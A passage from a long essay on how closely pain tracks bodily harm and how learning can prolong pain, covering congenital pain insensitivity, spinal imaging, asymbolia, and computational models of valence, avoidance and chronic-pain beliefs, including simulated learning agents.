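The two standards disagree about every case except the healed back, so they differ in more than wording. But a representationalist can remove the disagreement by changing what pain represents. On Cutter and Tye's account, the vaccination pain is partly false, because the damage is real but hardly bad for the child. The twinge is true if it represents a risk of at least 1%. The absence of pain during flight is correct if pain represents that protecting the leg is worthwhile at that moment. With these changes, the report is true exactly when the instruction is worth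 following, and the remaining question of whether pain describes or commands makes no difference to fitness.

A pain's usefulness is harder to check than its accuracy. A scan can show whether a ligament is torn, but it can't show what would have happened if the patient had ignored the pain. Learning makes usefulness even harder to judge, because much of a pain's benefit may come years later.

Experiments can at least distinguish an accurate report of damage from a signal set to control behavior, but researchers would have to keep the damage constant, tell people exactly how strong the stimulus was, and vary only the value of protecting themselves or of learning. If pain accurately reports damage, it should stay the same. The relief experiment comes close to this design, but its effect was small. Seymour predicts more specifically that, when people can act on what they learn, uncertainty should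 make brief pain worse and long-lasting pain milder. If pain were just a noisy report of damage, there would be no obvious reason for these opposite effects. Seymour describes the evidence as mixed, partly because giving people more control usually also makes them less uncertain.

Seymour also predicts that people whose nervous systems have suppressed a pain can still tell where it is and how strong the stimulus was, which bears on Klein's claim that pain contains no description. Descending control seems to act more on C fibres than on Aδ fibres, which carry finer detail, but Seymour knew of no behavioural test of the prediction. If people could still do this after losing the urge to protect themselves, part of pain would look like a report, and Klein would have to explain how the information survived without the command.

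## How closely pain follows harm

Fidelity is how closely the presence and strength of pain follow the harm it stands for. It fails when harm occurs without pain (a miss), when pain occurs without harm (a false alarm), or when pain is far too weak or too strong for the injury. The clearest misses occur in a few families in which some members have never felt pain.

### Born without pain

A ten-year-old boy who felt no pain performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) reports a later study of six children like him, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain anywhere in the body. They could feel touch, tickling, pressure, warmth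 and cold. They also noticed when a doctor squeezed the Achilles tendon, but did not find it unpleasant.

All six children had bitten their lips or tongues badly in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also broken bones or developed bone infections, which nobody recognised until the child limped or stopped using a limb.

Each child had inherited two faulty copies of SCN9A, the gene for Nav1.7, a sodium channel abundant in nociceptors. When the researchers put the faulty genes into cultured cells, the cells carried no more current than cells without the channel. The children's nerves looked normal under the microscope, so the most likely explanation is that their nociceptors were present but could not fire properly.

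The SCN9A form of painlessness shows what pain does more clearly than most others, because its only other known effect is a missing sense of smell. That could still cause some harm, since a person who can't smell may not notice rancid food or smoke. *Understanding the genetic basis of congenital insensitivity to pain* (Drissi, Woods and Woods, 2020) describes other forms, in which nociceptors never develop. People with the most common of these cannot sweat, so a fever can kill them, and they resist one common bacterium poorly because their immune cells need the same growth signal as their nociceptors.

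In people born unable to feel pain, the worst damage comes from ordinary use of the body. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* reports that nearly all older patients have Charcot joints, joints badly damaged by repeated injuries the person didn't feel, most often in the ankles, hips and lower back. According to Drissi and colleagues, the damage is present by age ten. Nesse and Schulkin attribute much of it to a lack of fidgeting, the small movements that relieve pressure on cartilage and skin before anything hurts.

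The older children Cox and colleagues met knew which actions were supposed to hurt, and even acted as if in pain after football tackles. But this knowledge does not seem to make children careful. Drissi and colleagues say that affected children learn during their first decade to say "ow", but not to avoid the things that would make other children say it. Boys in particular may never learn what is dangerous. Adult women with the condition tend to be cautious, so people can apparently learn some caution without feeling pain.

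How long people with the condition live is uncertain. The Conversation's *why don't some people feel pain?* mentions a lack of affected males over 20, and *Guided growth in the correction of knee deformity*, a surgical paper, notes that earlier reports stressed a short life, especially for males. Cox and colleagues mention "no reported increase in early mortality" in their families, but they were contrasting the children with mice that lack Nav1.7, which fail to feed and die soon after birth. Their oldest patient was 14, so the families could not show whether men with the condition die in their twenties.

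The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. GeneReviews reports fewer than 30 in the United Kingdom, and Drissi and colleagues say that many adults with the SCN9A form have gone undiagnosed or been disbelieved. People who avoid serious injury are less likely to see a geneticist, so the known cases may exaggerate the danger. But they also omit any child who died in a fall before being diagnosed, which would hide some of the danger.

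### Pain lost later, or lost in part

People who lose the ability to feel pain as adults have already learned what hurts, so their injuries show what happens when only the present signal is missing. Nesse and Schulkin report that people with leprosy can burn their fingers to the bone while smoking, and that people with syphilis develop Charcot joints when the disease destroys their pain pathways.

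Diabetes is a much more common cause of lost pain sensation. Over the years it damages the long nerves to the feet, and a person can then walk all day on a stone in their shoe and find an ulcer in the evening. They know that stones damage feet but can't feel that one is there. Diabetes also narrows the arteries and slows healing, so the missing pain is only part of why these ulcers become dangerous.

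Two cases of partial pain loss suggest that a person can feel much less pain than usual and still live a fairly ordinary life. In the Marsili family of Italy, a mutation in a gene called ZFHX2 greatly reduces pain without abolishing it. GeneReviews records that affected members feel headaches, back pain and the pain of childbirth, yet can eat large amounts of hot pepper without discomfort. In 2019, Habib and colleagues described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose hip had degenerated severely without hurting. She carries a deletion near the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. She often burned and cut herself without noticing, but she raised children and reached her seventies. She is also unusually free of anxiety, so pain may not be the only warning that is weaker in her.

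Some tissues produce no pain in anyone. Brain tissue, for example, has no nociceptors. Balduzzi (2026) points out in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* that a stroke can destroy a large area of cortex painlessly, while a small injury to the pathways that carry signals from the body can cause severe pain. Nociceptors also fail to detect ionising radiation, according to Drissi and colleagues. For most of history an animal could do little about either kind of damage, so there was little selection pressure to make it painful. This explanation is plausible, but explanations like it are easy to invent after the fact. A stronger test would rank tissues by how much an animal could have gained from protecting them, then check whether the ranking predicts the density of their nociceptors.

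### Pain with nothing wrong, or something wrong elsewhere

One woman with the SCN9A condition has experienced both kinds of error. *Case Report* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes how she broke her pelvis in several places, presumably during a painless labour, and walked on it for two months before anyone noticed. The broken bones had bled, and the blood pressed on a nerve root at the base of her spine. Four months after the birth, she began to feel buzzing and electric shocks in her legs, and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. Six years later, she still had these symptoms and said they hurt.

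Doctors call this neuropathic pain, which arises from injury or disease of the sensory nerves themselves. It was only partly a false alarm, because her nerve really was injured, but she felt the pain in her legs, and the fractures that had needed rest had not hurt at all. Her case also shows that neuropathic pain does not depend on Nav1.7, so someone who feels no pain from ordinary injuries can still have it.

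Other mutations in SCN9A have the opposite effect, making Nav1.7 open too easily or close too late. Cox and colleagues describe people with such mutations who get severe burning pain in their hands and feet from mild warmth or moderate exercise. These attacks are false alarms, because mild warmth does no damage. Changes to a single channel can thus lead to missed harm or to false alarms. Milder variants might do the same on a smaller scale, which would give natural selection differences to act on.

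Phantom limb pain can come from real damage, even though the missing limb can't be harmed. The cut nerves in the stump can grow into a tangle called a neuroma, and Balduzzi notes that when this kind of damage drives the signal, the person feels real damage in the wrong place. In other amputees the cause may lie in the brain, which reorganises after losing its input from the limb. Sgourdou (2022), in *The Consciousness of Pain*, reports that mental imagery can reduce phantom pain, so brain activity can affect the pain whatever its origin. Which cause dominates matters for fidelity, because pain from a neuroma is wrong only about location, whereas pain that starts in the brain is wrong about whether there is any damage. The difference matters less for the amputee's behaviour, since resting a missing foot protects nothing in either case.

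### Worn spines that do not hurt

To tell whether pain is too strong or too weak for the damage, researchers need to measure the damage without asking about pain. Spinal imaging comes closest to doing this. In 2015 Brinjikji and colleagues pooled 33 studies that had scanned the spines of 3,110 people without back pain.

| Age | Degenerated discs | Bulging discs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 30% |
| 30 | 52% | 40% |
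| 40 | 68% | 50% |
| 50 | 80% | 60% |
| 60 | 88% | 69% |
| 70 | 93% | 77% |
| 80 | 96% | 84% |

Most people over 30 have a degenerated disc that causes them no pain. This is a failure of pain to signal harm only if the degeneration is harmful, and a disc that shrinks and dries out with age may be no more harmful than grey hair. The scans show that the tissue has changed, but not whether the change will harm the person.

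The link between disc degeneration on scans and back pain is weak but real. In a second analysis, of adults aged 50 or younger, Brinjikji and colleagues found degenerated discs in 57% of those with low back pain and 34% of those without. Suppose these rates hold in a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have low back pain. About 57 of those 100 would have degenerated discs, as would about 310 of the other 900. Low back pain would then affect about 16% of people with degenerated discs and 7% of people without them, so about five in six people with degenerated discs would have no low back pain.

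Painkillers offer another way to study errors of size. Nesse and Schulkin report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster. If that is because they feel less pain and move more, the pain was helping to protect their joints. But people with worse joints probably take more of these drugs, and the drugs may affect the joint directly, so the finding is suggestive at best.

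### Pain that nobody minds

People with pain asymbolia can perceive a painful stimulus but do not react to it as something bad. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage that included the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Their basic sensation was intact, but they did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body or react to threatening gestures.

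Klein's view implies the second finding, that people who feel pain without any urge to act on it have also stopped caring about other threats to their bodies. But six patients with large brain injuries can't establish that view, because the injuries may have damaged several separate functions of the insula at once.

Surgeons have produced a similar condition on purpose. Sgourdou describes cingulotomy, an operation on the anterior cingulate cortex for people with unbearable chronic pain. Afterwards, patients still feel the pain but do not mind it. She calls this asymbolia as well, though it resembles the effect of morphine more than the condition of Berthier's patients, who ignored new injuries and threats. A sensation can stay accurate while its effect on behaviour disappears, so a patient may locate a burn correctly and still leave the hand where it is.

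### A model of felt and unfelt harm

Balduzzi has proposed a single mathematical account of all these errors. His paper is theoretical and includes simulations of an extremely simple body, but no new data from people or animals. Its most useful idea for judging how closely pain follows harm is a distinction between the routes by which harm can affect a body.

Balduzzi begins with how responsive the body is. If we nudged each adjustable setting inside it, such as the strength of a connection between nerve cells, and recorded how much each of its actions changed, we would get a table of sensitivities called a Jacobian, **J**. Its scale, ‖**J**‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When the scale is zero, nothing the body does responds to anything, which is roughly death. Balduzzi uses the logarithm, λ = log ‖**J**‖, so halving the scale always lowers λ by 0.69. The same absolute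 loss of scale therefore lowers λ more in a body that is already close to death.

Some conditions, which he calls essential variables (*e*), run down unless the body acts to restore them, such as its energy reserve and the state of its tissues. Others are internal inputs (*u*), which carry information about the first kind, such as the activity of nociceptors, hormones that indicate hunger, and forecasts. Valence, how good or bad the body feels, is the change in λ that comes through the internal inputs:

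*v* = Σ (∂λ/∂*u*) × (d*u*/d*t*)

Each term multiplies how strongly λ depends on an internal input by how fast that input is changing. The grounded part of *v* comes from changes in the body's real condition, and the ungrounded part comes from everything else, such as drugs, mistaken forecasts and stray nerve activity. Damage also affects λ directly, without going through the internal inputs, and Balduzzi hypothesizes that nobody feels this effect. On this account, a false alarm is an ungrounded change, and a miss is harm that has only this direct effect.

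Pain in the model depends on how receptors alter activity. At each location *i* in the body, activity is multiplied by a gain *G*, where

log *G*ᵢ = *a r*ᵢ + *b* Σ*r*

Here *r*ᵢ is the activity of the receptors at that place, and Σ*r* is the total receptor activity over the whole body. If *a* is negative, the body guards the injured part, and if *b* is negative, the whole body rests.

In an example with invented numbers, a body has 32 equally responsive locations, with *a* = −2 and *b* = −0.5. One location loses a tenth of its tissue, and its receptor values rise from 0 to 0.1.

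| Condition | Felt change in λ | Unfelt change in λ |
|---|---|---|
| Injury in an intact body | −0.055 | −0.003 |
| Injury without receptors | 0 | −0.003 |
| Injury with receptors but no gain | 0 | −0.003 |
| Receptors driven without injury | −0.055 | 0 |

Nearly all of the felt change, 0.05, comes from the whole body slowing down, and only about 0.005 comes from the injured spot. Balduzzi uses this difference to explain why an injury can have a definite location and still ruin the whole day.

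His own experiment on these four conditions also used 32 locations, with a reflex that withdrew the injured part. He ran it on ten randomly generated bodies. Intact bodies always felt bad when injured, mostly at the damaged place. Without receptors, the body felt nothing and lost more tissue because it no longer withdrew at the right time. Without the gain, the receptors still triggered withdrawal but produced no feeling. When he drove the receptors without an injury, the body felt bad but lost no tissue. He matches the last three results to congenital insensitivity, asymbolia and phantom pain, respectively.

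He did much the same with hunger. When he cut the body's energy supply and blocked the signal that tracks its reserve, the reserve ran down as usual but the body felt no hunger. When he made the signal show half the true reserve, the body felt hungry at once. It also foraged less, which lowered its reserve, so the false signal caused part of the shortage it indicated. People who protect a healed back for years may weaken it in a similar way.

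Forecasts can mislead too. In another experiment, a cue came five steps before a drain on the reserve, and the body learned to feel bad at the cue. If the drain never came, the body felt relief, although its reserve had barely changed. The same forecast error felt worse when the reserve was low.

### Learning how much an injury should hurt

In the experiments so far, Balduzzi chose the gain by hand. The choice was not a good one, because slowing the whole body weakened its withdrawal and made it lose tissue. He therefore let the body learn *a* and *b*. It now had to forage, foraging strained any injured part, and repairs used up energy. The body learned to increase a score equal to the log scale without the gain, so it could improve the score only by preserving energy and tissue.

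When repair took the usual amount of resources, the body learned to guard the injury and rest. As Balduzzi increased the resources needed for repair, the body rested more and the injury hurt more. The body also lost less tissue than before learning. Balduzzi concludes that pain comes to follow an injury's burden on the whole body, which is a better kind of fidelity than following the amount of torn tissue. A small wound that takes many resources to repair should hurt more than a larger one that takes few.

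The learner had an advantage that no animal has in its own lifetime, because it was scored on its true energy and tissue. The result is therefore more like what evolution might do over many generations than what a child does after a burn. The strength of guarding also reached a limit Balduzzi had set, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the best guarding would have been.

When he removed the receptors from a trained body, it still felt the injury, though more weakly, because repairs drained its energy reserve and it felt the loss as hunger. Real people with no nociceptors might get a similar indirect warning, but the children in Pakistan evidently did not get enough of one to notice a fracture.

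In a further experiment, Balduzzi let hunger change how much the injured body rested. All ten bodies learned to rest less when they were hungry, which reduced the pain from their receptors. Their total bad feeling hardly changed, however, because their hunger deepened, and they lost more tissue. Researchers have found that hunger-sensing nerve cells suppress inflammatory pain in mice. Balduzzi built the connection between hunger and pain into the model, so the bodies learned only its direction and strength.

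Finally, he changed the score to include the gain itself. The body could now score well by raising the gain, whatever happened to its energy and tissue. It learned to become more active everywhere when injured. The injury felt good at first, but the reserve soon collapsed, the tissue was lost, and the body felt far worse than either a trained or an untrained one. Balduzzi calls this body a wirehead, a system that acts on the signal instead of the condition it is meant to track. He adds that learning to protect the body would feel bad, because it makes injuries hurt more, while learning to become a wirehead would feel very good. If he is right, an animal that could adjust its own pain based on how the adjustment felt would choose the wrong setting.

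### What the model leaves open

Balduzzi says that the results of the four-condition experiment follow from his definitions and hand-chosen settings. The model counts harm as felt only if it is signalled, so removing the signal will produce unfelt harm. The model organises the clinical cases neatly but adds no evidence about them. Balduzzi also admits that asymbolia fits badly, because his simulated body still withdraws from injury, whereas real patients often don't.

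Steady pain is a more serious difficulty for the model. Valence is a rate of change, so a constant signal causes no feeling. For pain to last, the signals must keep pushing λ down. A felt change of −0.01 per second lasting an hour adds up to −36, which would divide the body's responsiveness by about 4 × 10¹⁵. Balduzzi replies that unfelt changes can push λ back up at the same time, and that sensitisation can keep the signals changing during strong pain. He accepts that pain that persisted under constant signals would be evidence against his theory. But the first reply makes the theory hard to test unless someone can measure the unfelt changes separately.

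### What the errors mean for the four views

Cases where harm causes no pain support the idea that evolution shaped what hurts, so that each person doesn't have to learn it. Children who feel no pain injure themselves in the ways that an inborn dislike of damage would prevent, and telling them what is dangerous does not protect them well. The cautious women are evidence that adults can partly make up for missing pain by reasoning, as one would expect if the inborn dislike helps most in early life.

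The best support for Branwen's view that pain checks a planner's mistakes comes from people who lose the ability to feel pain later in life. The boy who walked on coals had neither pain to check his plans nor memories of it, so his case can't show which absence mattered. Diabetics with numb feet remember pain but still get hurt, which shows that a continuing signal is needed, but not that it must be unpleasant. Counting the injuries that people with asymbolia suffer at home, and comparing them with those of people who have similar brain damage but normal pain, would test whether it must be.

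Nesse and Schulkin argue that disorders of excessive pain are far more common than disorders of deficient pain because excess does less harm to fitness. Chronic back pain is common, while only about one person in a million is born unable to feel pain. But this compares a condition people can acquire at any age with a rare inherited one, and it leaves out millions of diabetics with numb feet. The scans also show that most worn discs cause no pain, whereas a pain system that responds too readily should make them hurt unless they are nearly harmless. The finding that injured squid survived better when sensitised is more direct evidence for this view, because the researchers counted deaths.

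On the view that pain is an instruction, the absence of pain from a worn disc is correct whenever rest would not help, and phantom pain is an instruction to protect a body part that no longer exists. The view fits these facts, but it would also fit most others until someone measures whether acting on a given pain does any good.

All four views would be easier to judge if researchers measured harm without relying on pain to find it. Clinics mostly see people in pain, so painless injuries are missing from their records, and a scan detects changed tissue without showing whether the change matters. A study could instead scan many people without back pain, follow them for twenty years, and record who lost strength, mobility or work. If degenerated discs predicted these losses in people who had felt no pain, the discs would count as harm that pain failed to signal. Otherwise, the absence of pain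 would have been accurate.

Even a small register of people born without pain could settle whether they are more likely to die young. Suppose 1% of boys in a population die before the age of 20, but 10% of boys without pain do. Among 30 affected boys followed from birth, the expected number of deaths would be three instead of 0.3. If painlessness made no difference, three or more deaths would occur only about three times in a thousand. The register would have to enrol children through genetic testing of affected families, before any injury brought them to a doctor, and compare them with their unaffected brothers. A second comparison, with people born without a sense of smell but with normal pain, would help show how much of the danger comes from the missing sense of smell.

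## How pain teaches the wrong lesson

A man who hurt his back a year ago and still refuses to bend learned something useful at first. While the tissue was torn, bending made the injury worse, and keeping still helped it heal. The lesson became harmful only when he kept following it after his back had healed. *Learning and Unlearning of Pain* (Cordier and Diers, 2018) reviews several ways in which ordinary learning can prolong pain, or the disability that comes with it, long after an injury, and most of them can occur in people who learn normally.

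### The avoidance trap

Suppose bending is worth +1 to the man once his back has healed, because it lets him tie his shoes and pick up his children, and keeping his back stiff is worth 0. The injury has lowered his stored value for bending to −5. If he always takes the action with the higher stored value, he will never bend again. The update rule changes an action's value only when he tries it, so the value for bending stays at −5.

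Suppose he does try, and his learning rate is 0.2. The first painless bend raises the value from −5 to −5 + 0.2(1 + 5) = −3.8, and the second raises it to −2.84. After *n* painless bends, the value is

1 − 6 × 0.8ⁿ

This is still just below 0 after eight bends and reaches 0.19 after nine, so it takes nine painless bends to make bending more attractive than guarding. But if he bends on only 2.5% of the occasions when he could, perhaps because he drops his keys and reaches for them without thinking, nine bends take about 360 choices. That is more than a month at ten choices a day, or about a year at one a day.

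Mistakes in the other direction are much easier to correct. If he valued a harmful exercise at +5 when it was worth −1, he would do it at every opportunity, and his estimate would fall below 0 after nine sessions. A learner that avoids what it dislikes rarely gets evidence about things it underrates, so excessive fears can last even when the signal is accurate and the learning rule is fair.

The learning rule may also be biased. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* mentions recent models in which people perceive pain with a confirmation bias. A simple way to model this bias is to have the man learn half as fast from painless bends as from painful ones. With a rate of 0.1, he would need 18 painless tries instead of nine, or about 720 choices.

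Clinicians describe this trap with the fear-avoidance model. Khalid and Tubbs (2017), in *Neuroanatomy and Neuropsychology of Pain*, summarise it as a cycle in which people who take their pain to mean something terrible avoid moving, which leaves them more disabled and still in pain. Cordier and Diers add that sitting, bending or even thinking about bending can make such people anxious and cause their muscles to tense, and that unused muscles waste. When the man finally bends, his back may then hurt for a new reason, so avoidance can create some of the harm he feared.

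Pain can also teach people to rest more than they should. If a woman walks until her hip hurts and then sits down, the pain fades, and the relief rewards her for sitting. She learns to walk less. Cordier and Diers recommend stopping before the pain starts. A patient counts how many stairs she can climb in a minute, say 50, and from then on climbs only 80% as many, or 40, in a minute. She then climbs without pain, so rest brings no relief that would reward her for stopping.

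All of this assumes that the movement no longer hurts. If sensitised tissue still returns −1 every time the man bends, the value climbs from −5 towards −1 but never passes it, however often he tries. Pain is his only measure of what bending is worth, so −1 is the correct value to learn from it, even though the signal itself is wrong.

### Fear that spreads to safe movements

People usually apply what they learn about one movement to similar ones. Lifting a box feels much like bending, so the injury might lower the value of lifting to −3 even though lifting never hurt. The man would then need seven painless lifts before lifting seemed better than leaving the box where it was. If the fear spread to five such movements, he would need 35 painless tries in addition to the nine bends.

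Bending without pain may do little to reduce these other fears. According to Cordier and Diers, people who learn to fear a movement generalise that fear easily, but when they unlearn it, the change is specific to the movement they practised and the place where they practised it. A patient who learns to bend calmly in a physiotherapist's clinic may still be afraid to bend in his own kitchen.

Unlearning also doesn't erase the original fear. It adds a second memory that suppresses the first, and the fear can return with time, in a new setting or after a new bout of pain. Even the simple update rule produces relapses. If a flare-up worth −5 comes right after the ninth painless bend, the value drops from 0.19 to −0.84, and the man needs three more painless tries, or about 120 choices at his old rate. Cordier and Diers therefore advise therapists to hold many sessions within a short period, in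 varied places, and at both calm and stressful times.

How fast people learn such fears depends partly on where the pain is. In *Enhanced pain-related conditioning for face compared to hand pain*, Schmidt, Forkmann and colleagues (2020) showed 34 healthy volunteers three shapes on a screen. One shape preceded an electric shock to the forehead on 12 of its 16 appearances, another preceded a shock to the hand just as often, and the third never preceded a shock. The researchers adjusted both shocks to feel like about 70 on a 100-point pain scale. The volunteers came to dislike the shape paired with forehead shocks faster than the one paired with hand shocks, and they were more afraid of face pain than hand pain from the start.

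After the shocks stopped, the volunteers' dislike of the two shapes faded at rates that were not significantly different. The next day, three unannounced shocks to each place seemed to revive only the dislike of the shape paired with forehead shocks, but the evidence for this was weak. Faster learning about the face makes sense for an animal whose eyes and mouth are there. It might also leave people more prone to lasting facial pain, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest, though a two-day experiment on volunteers cannot show that.

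They also cite studies in which people who already had chronic pain tended to learn stronger fears, distinguish less well between a signal for pain and a harmless one, and generalise their fear more widely. In one study, patients with chronic back pain or headaches tensed their muscles more than healthy people did in response to a signal for pain. But years of pain could change how a person learns, so these comparisons can't show whether the unusual learning came first. To find out, researchers would have to test people before they were injured, or very soon afterwards, and see whose pain persisted.

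### When pain brings rewards

In the 1970s the psychologist Wilbert Fordyce argued that behaviours such as limping and moaning can continue after an injury has healed because they have been rewarded. A person who limps or moans may receive sympathy and help that they would not get for walking normally. Limping can also ease the pain, which is a further reward.

Painkillers can work in the same way. Doctors and relatives often advise patients to take a pill only when the pain becomes severe. Relief then follows only severe pain. Cordier and Diers warn that patients who learn this link may take more and more medicine, and recommend doses at fixed times so that relief doesn't depend on how much the patient hurts.

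They also describe a test in which patients reported more pain when a partner who usually responded with comfort and care was present than when the partner was absent. They say research has confirmed Fordyce's assumptions and shown that rewards can change the sensation of pain as well as the behaviour. Adamczyk, Luedtke and colleagues (2018) are more cautious in *Pain rewarded*, their plan for reviewing the experiments. They say that many clinicians and researchers take the idea for granted although nobody has systematically summarised the evidence, and that attempts to control pain through rewards have varied in their success.

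Rating pain is itself a behavior, so a volunteer whom an experimenter praises for high ratings may give higher ones without feeling more pain. Adamczyk and colleagues planned to exclude experiments from their pooled analysis if participants had probably guessed the purpose. They also separated two possible effects. In one, a person rates the same painful heat as worse than before. In the other, the person still reports pain after the heat has fallen below the level at which it first hurt. The second effect would be closer to pain that outlasts an injury.

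Fordyce's patients learn correctly that limping brings sympathy, and they need not be pretending. They go wrong only in the long run, if the immediate reward leads them to give up work, exercise and friendships that would have been worth more.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

A person can also go on hurting because he believes he is injured and reads every sensation in that light. Eckert, Pabst and Endres (2022), in *A Bayesian model for chronic pain*, describe this with Bayes' rule:

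*p*(pain | sensation) = *p*(sensation | pain) × *p*(pain) / *p*(sensation)

Here "pain" is a state of the body that the observer has to infer. *p*(pain) is the probability the observer gave that state before the sensation, and *p*(sensation | pain) is how often such a sensation would occur in that state. The result on the left determines what the observer feels. The body can switch states at each time step, so the observer also needs expectations about how long pain lasts.

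| The observer's belief | Healthy | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain is present at the start | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A sensation will be noxious if pain is present | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A sensation will be noxious if pain is absent | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Pain will continue at the next step | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pain will begin after a pain-free step | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A harmless sensation lowers the healthy observer's probability of pain from 20% to about 5%, and a noxious one raises it to about 67%. The chronic pain observer's probability stays at 90% after either sensation. This observer assumes noxious sensations are equally common with or without pain, so neither sensation is evidence for or against pain.

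The observer's expectations about the future would also undo reassurance. If its present probability of pain is *p*, the next one, before any new sensation, is 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), or 0.7 + 0.1*p*. If a therapist persuaded the observer that it was entirely free of pain, the probability would rise to 70% after one step and 77% after two, then settle at about 78%.

Eckert and colleagues simulated giving both observers a run of noxious sensations and, later, a run of harmless ones. The healthy observer's probability of pain rose and then fell, while the other's stayed high. They then simulated ten sessions of exposure therapy, in which patients practise the movements they fear. Each session was a single harmless sensation, and the simulated patients expected pain 70% of the time in the long run. The probability of pain dipped slightly and then rose again in a patient who could not tell what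 sensations meant. It fell faster and stayed low for longer in a patient who read sensations accurately. The researchers suggest that some people may need to relearn what their sensations mean before exposure can help them.

Relearning to read sensations accurately may not be enough. If the chronic pain observer reads sensations as accurately as the healthy one but still expects pain to return at every step, then by Bayes' rule an unbroken run of harmless sensations lowers its estimated probability of pain only to about 39%. Its beliefs about how pain persists also have to change, and Eckert and colleagues list these as a separate target for treatment.

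The model simplifies sensations to either noxious or harmless, and the researchers did not fit it to data from patients. The chronic pain observer also starts with its unusual beliefs, so the simulations show how such beliefs could keep pain going but not how anyone comes to hold them. Eckert and colleagues mention early injuries, hard experiences and fearful parents as possible origins.

### Caution that cuts off the evidence

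The observer in Eckert's model only receives sensations, but a real animal can also seek them out, for instance by putting some weight on a sore leg. Mahajan and colleagues quantify this choice in their model of an injured animal.

| Action | Value if injured | Value if healed |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probing the injury | −4 | 0 |
| Waiting | −0.5 | −0.5 |

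If the leg is equally likely to be injured or healed, activity is worth −150 on average and rest is worth 0. Without further evidence, activity is the better choice only if the chance of injury is below two in seven, or about 29%. An animal that knew whether the leg had healed could get 100 either way, so a probe that reveals something about the leg is well worth an average loss of 2. Mahajan and colleagues offer this to explain why people keep testing an injury even though it hurts.

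The researchers then simulated an agent that had already healed without knowing it. With the values in the table, it probed, found out and became active in most cases. When they raised the pain of probing an injury from 4 to 16, it preferred to wait. Waiting also gave it some evidence, but of poorer quality, so it went on believing in the injury for longer and more often ended by resting. (The paper at one point calls rest the best final choice for a healed agent, but by its own numbers that is activity.)

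Unlike the man in the avoidance trap, who repeats whichever action has the higher value, this agent plans perfectly and understands that probing would teach it something. It still gets stuck, because its belief that it may be injured makes probing painful. In the model, the pain of probing is the harm the agent expects, averaged over its belief. An agent that is 80% sure of an injury expects a harm of 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, even though the injury has healed.

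In Mahajan and colleagues' model, agents that began by underestimating a real injury felt more pain in total, because they had to probe it repeatedly before they accepted that it was there. Healed agents that began by overestimating an injury went on believing in it for longer. Mahajan and colleagues assume, but did not test, that lasting pain is simply the belief in an injury. The model also leaves out healing itself, since the injury never changes while the agent is deciding.

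### Sensitisation that feeds itself

The nerves can also keep the wrong signal going, through a feedback loop that Khalid and Tubbs describe. Damaged tissue releases chemicals that make nociceptors fire more easily. Active nociceptors release substances that widen nearby blood vessels, so fluid leaks into the tissue and immune cells arrive. These cells add to the inflammation, which excites the nociceptors further.

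A second change occurs in the spinal cord, where strong or repeated signals make the receiving cells respond more to later signals, and the cells that normally damp them down become less effective. Weak input, such as a light touch, can then hurt. The change can spread to neighbouring cells, so the pain extends beyond the injured area. At first, these effects reverse when the painful input stops. If the input continues long enough, cells begin to switch different genes on and off, and the change becomes much harder to reverse.

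Sensitisation may well help an animal in the days after a wound, as the results from injured squid suggest. In the bending example, though, it turns a reward of +1 into −1. Trying to bend during this period still helps. A man who keeps trying brings his stored value up to about −1, and when the sensitisation fades he needs only four painless bends to recover. A man who stopped trying at −5 needs nine, and because he no longer bends, he has no way of noticing that the tissue has changed.

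### Artificial agents that believe they are in pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, put beliefs like those of Eckert's two observers into reinforcement learners. Each agent lived on a grid of 49 squares, one of which held food, and was scored on the number of steps it spent there. It learned from its well-being, defined as its happiness minus a multiple of its belief that it was in pain. Happiness depended, in various combinations, on the food itself, on whether things went better than expected and on how they compared with a fixed standard. The agent counted any happiness below zero as a noxious sensation. Some agents interpreted these sensations with the healthy beliefs and others with the chronic pain beliefs.

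In one world the food stayed in place for 2,500 steps, and in the other it moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps over a life of 5,000. For each kind of agent, the researchers searched a large set of reward functions and learning settings for the best. The averages below are for agents whose happiness included both food and expectations in the first world and only food in the second.

| Agent | Steps at fixed food | Steps at moving food |
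|---|---|---|
| No pain belief | 1,973 | 1,587 |
| Healthy pain beliefs | 2,296 | 3,102 |
| Chronic pain beliefs | 2,295 | 4,143 |

The best agents with chronic pain beliefs did extremely well when the food moved. In a related comparison, Petrowski and Gašić found that such an agent's total well-being over its life was negative, and that its momentary well-being rose to about zero only when it reached the food. They compare this to people taking painkillers or addictive drugs for relief.

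A simpler explanation fits the results. The chronic pain observer's belief in pain stays at about 78% whatever it senses, so the agent loses the same amount from every reward. Over a fixed lifespan, this loss doesn't change the best course of action, but it makes a learner explore more, which an agent needs to do when its food keeps moving. Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic model comes close to a constant deduction.

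Nothing in the simulation can be injured, so "pain" here means little more than a run of disappointing results. When happiness depended only on comparison with the fixed standard and the food stayed put, agents without a pain belief did about as well as those with one. Some of the agents tested with chronic pain beliefs did worse than any with healthy ones. But the study shows that a learner can be miserable and still succeed, which is a reason not to judge a pain system only by results.

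*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) uses a simulation to study the opposite mistake, forgetting pain too soon. It models a floor layer whose knee wears out at a rate he could measure only by wearing it out. Each year he divides his time among several kinds of work to maximise his output while keeping the total pain he expects below a limit. He learns how much a kind of work harms his knee only by doing it, and he assumes that work he hasn't felt does no harm.

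| How the floor layer works | Age when the career ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but soon forgets it | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

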